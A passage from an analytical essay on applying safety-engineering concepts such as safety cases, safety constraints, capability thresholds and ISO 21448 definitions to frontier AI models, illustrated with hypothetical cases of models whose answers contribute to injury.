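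Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise frontier safety cases because developers make the argument too late. In other industries, a safety case starts with the system's development and continues until it is taken out of service. Frontier AI developers tend to argue at release that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test planes did not crash.

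The inability argument that Shah and colleagues describe is open to this criticism because it relies on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that such tests are useful evidence, but the tests do not explain why the next version will also lack the capability.

Feakins and colleagues also object that, in one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Some researchers propose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest part of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues think this would hide how decisions at one stage affect the others.

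They argue that researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and that this record no longer supports AI safety cases if developers adopt the name without the methods.

The criticism is reasonable, but the alternative is still preliminary. It covers only two hazardous events, relies on published research instead of one developer's records, and has no industry standard to derive safety requirements from. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on frontier AI.

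Leaving the cause out of the definition also means that the assessor has to return to it when choosing controls. "The model can help a poisoner" is a correct entry, but engineers still need to know whether to rewrite the policy, improve the filter or restrict access.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose defining a system as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, rather than treating safety mainly as low risk. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. Keeping the overall risk reasonable would usually be one of several constraints.

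Driverless taxis in San Francisco obstructed emergency crews by stopping cautiously, which shows why Koopman and Widen want other categories for recording harm. They think it is impractical for a vehicle's designers to analyse every effect of this kind on the rest of the city. It is easier to write a rule, such as requiring the taxi to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever the software calculates about the risk of collision.

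Constraints can also cover patterns that no single incident reveals. Of the 74 cases of interference the fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. Koopman and Widen therefore define risk to include patterns of losses and how much they matter to the people affected. In another of their examples, automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which would still violate a constraint on the risk to pedestrians.

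They replace "harm" with "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment and wider costs to society. They add that blame does not affect whether a loss has occurred. The injuries in Cases 3 and 4 are therefore losses, even if the user is entirely to blame.

Whether the model violated a constraint is a separate matter:

- In Case 2, it violated a constraint such as "Anyone who learns how to remove a guard must also learn how to refit it".
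- In Case 3, it violated nothing if the only constraint concerned stated or visible purposes. A limit on how much detail any unapproved user may receive could cover the case.
- In Case 4, it violated a constraint against helping people who say they want to injure someone.

The assessor needs a list of the people affected, their requirements, and evidence that the product meets them. Using these requirements as the standard has an advantage over using the developer's own policy, because the developer cannot shorten its policy to remove a constraint that others have imposed.

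But somebody still has to think of the constraint. If nobody had foreseen that people forget to refit guards, the explanation in Case 2 would have violated no constraint. Stakeholders also disagree. In Case 3, students want full answers while possible victims want less detail, and the definitions do not specify whose requirement should become the constraint. Koopman and Widen offer their proposal as the start of a discussion.

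They also reject keeping the old terms and interpreting them more broadly, because companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation costs least. A standard should also be clear without separate guidance on how to read it.

Anyone who relies on the contribution reading of ISO 21448 faces a serious problem. That reading may well be the better one, but a company can adopt the shortfall reading if it prefers and record no insufficiency in Case 2.

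### Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Several developers and governments first assess what a model can do, before anyone has asked it for help. Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies did this in 2025. OpenAI rated a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic assigned safety levels based partly on weapons-related knowledge and abilities, and Google DeepMind set critical capability levels in various fields.

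Cases 3 and 4 do not need separate entries under this approach. If they involve one of the listed dangers, both are ways someone might get help from a model that has crossed a threshold. The assessor needs capability tests and evidence about safeguards, but does not need to know what the user intends. If the user's method is ordinary, such as a common household poison, the frameworks may not cover it. They do not cover case 2, because none of their thresholds concerns saw guards.

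European law has a similar limit. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Bengio and colleagues add that signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents, so the Code also requires evidence from after release.

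California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which also gives developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

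These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a document contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment, so a different idea of good risk management could give different scores.

Among other weaknesses, they found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, which is how a developer would discover a danger like the one in Case 2. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and a capability threshold alone does not define that level.

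Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. The assessor should therefore record the edition of the framework, as with a behaviour specification.

### Failures and unwanted effects

Failing to do what one should is philosophically different from doing it with an unwanted effect. A painkiller that relieves pain but damages the stomach has worked, and the damage is a side effect. Case 2 is similar, since the model explained the guard correctly and an injury followed.

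The category suits Case 2 because it doesn't imply that the model broke down or lacked an ability. It suits the other cases less well, because whether it applies depends on whose wishes count. In Case 3, the user wanted the injury but the developer did not. In Case 4, the help was itself a failure if the developer had specified a refusal.

To record a side effect, the assessor needs evidence that the product did its job and that the injury resulted from its use. Injury reports would help establish the second point. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events after AI models are released, because they argue that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every substantial harm. Such reports could include all three cases before anyone had settled the cause. But classifying an effect as a side effect does not establish whether it was acceptable. The stomach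 damage may be acceptable given the relief from severe pain, whereas the missing reminder about the guard had no comparable benefit.

### Amending ISO 21448 to extend the term

The case for extending "functional insufficiency" is that it already connects a harm to a remedy. If Case 2 is recorded as an "insufficiency of specification", engineers can see that the model followed its rule and that the rule needs to change. The assessor can then use the rest of ISO's method to identify the triggering condition, set an acceptance criterion and check whether the new rule works. "Misuse", "side effect" and a capability threshold lead less directly to a remedy.

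Given Koopman and Widen's warning, though, the extension should come from new wording rather than just a generous reading of the current text. ISO would have to change the standard's scope (clause 1) and several definitions in clause 3.

| Provision | Present wording | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: products covered | Certain functions of series-production road vehicles | Include general-purpose models, or let a separate standard adopt the definitions |
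| Definition of hazard | Harm caused by hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level" | Refer to the whole product, and include behaviour that contributes to harm through a person's later action |
| Hazardous behaviour | No definition | Add one that starts from harm, with a threshold |
| Insufficiency of specification | A specification, "possibly incomplete" | Add "or incorrect", and state that the function may follow the specification exactly |
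| Note on intended behaviour | Describes it as not representing unreasonable risk | Remove the phrase, or make clear that this is only the developer's belief |
| Definition of misuse, and exclusion of feature abuse | Leave out use intended to cause harm and clear, deliberate abuse | Include foreseeable malicious requests when the product itself composes the dangerous help |

The threshold for hazardous behaviour is the hardest part to write. ISO could not simply set it at unreasonable risk, because its validation targets already tolerate some hazardous behaviour. It could instead require developers to state for each subject when an answer counts as hazardous, as they do for an unwanted tug on the steering wheel. For saw guards, an answer might count as hazardous if it explains how to remove the guard but doesn't mention refitting it.

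ISO should leave the definition of performance insufficiency as it is, so that the term refers only to limited capability. In Case 3, the assessor can instead record the capability as the hazard, and also record an insufficiency of specification if the rules allow more detail than the acceptance criterion does.

If ISO applied the last change in the table to every vehicle function, car makers would have to do the endless analysis of deliberate harm that the current exclusion lets them avoid. Limiting the change to products that generate dangerous help when asked would avoid most of this work, but ISO would have to decide how to treat a car with a built-in language model.

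ISO could split these changes between documents. Since the current revision keeps the old scope, the first and last changes would fit better in a separate standard for AI models. The other four would also help car engineers if "product" is read as the vehicle. They would establish that a rule to follow half a second behind the vehicle in front can be an insufficiency even if the rule is complete.
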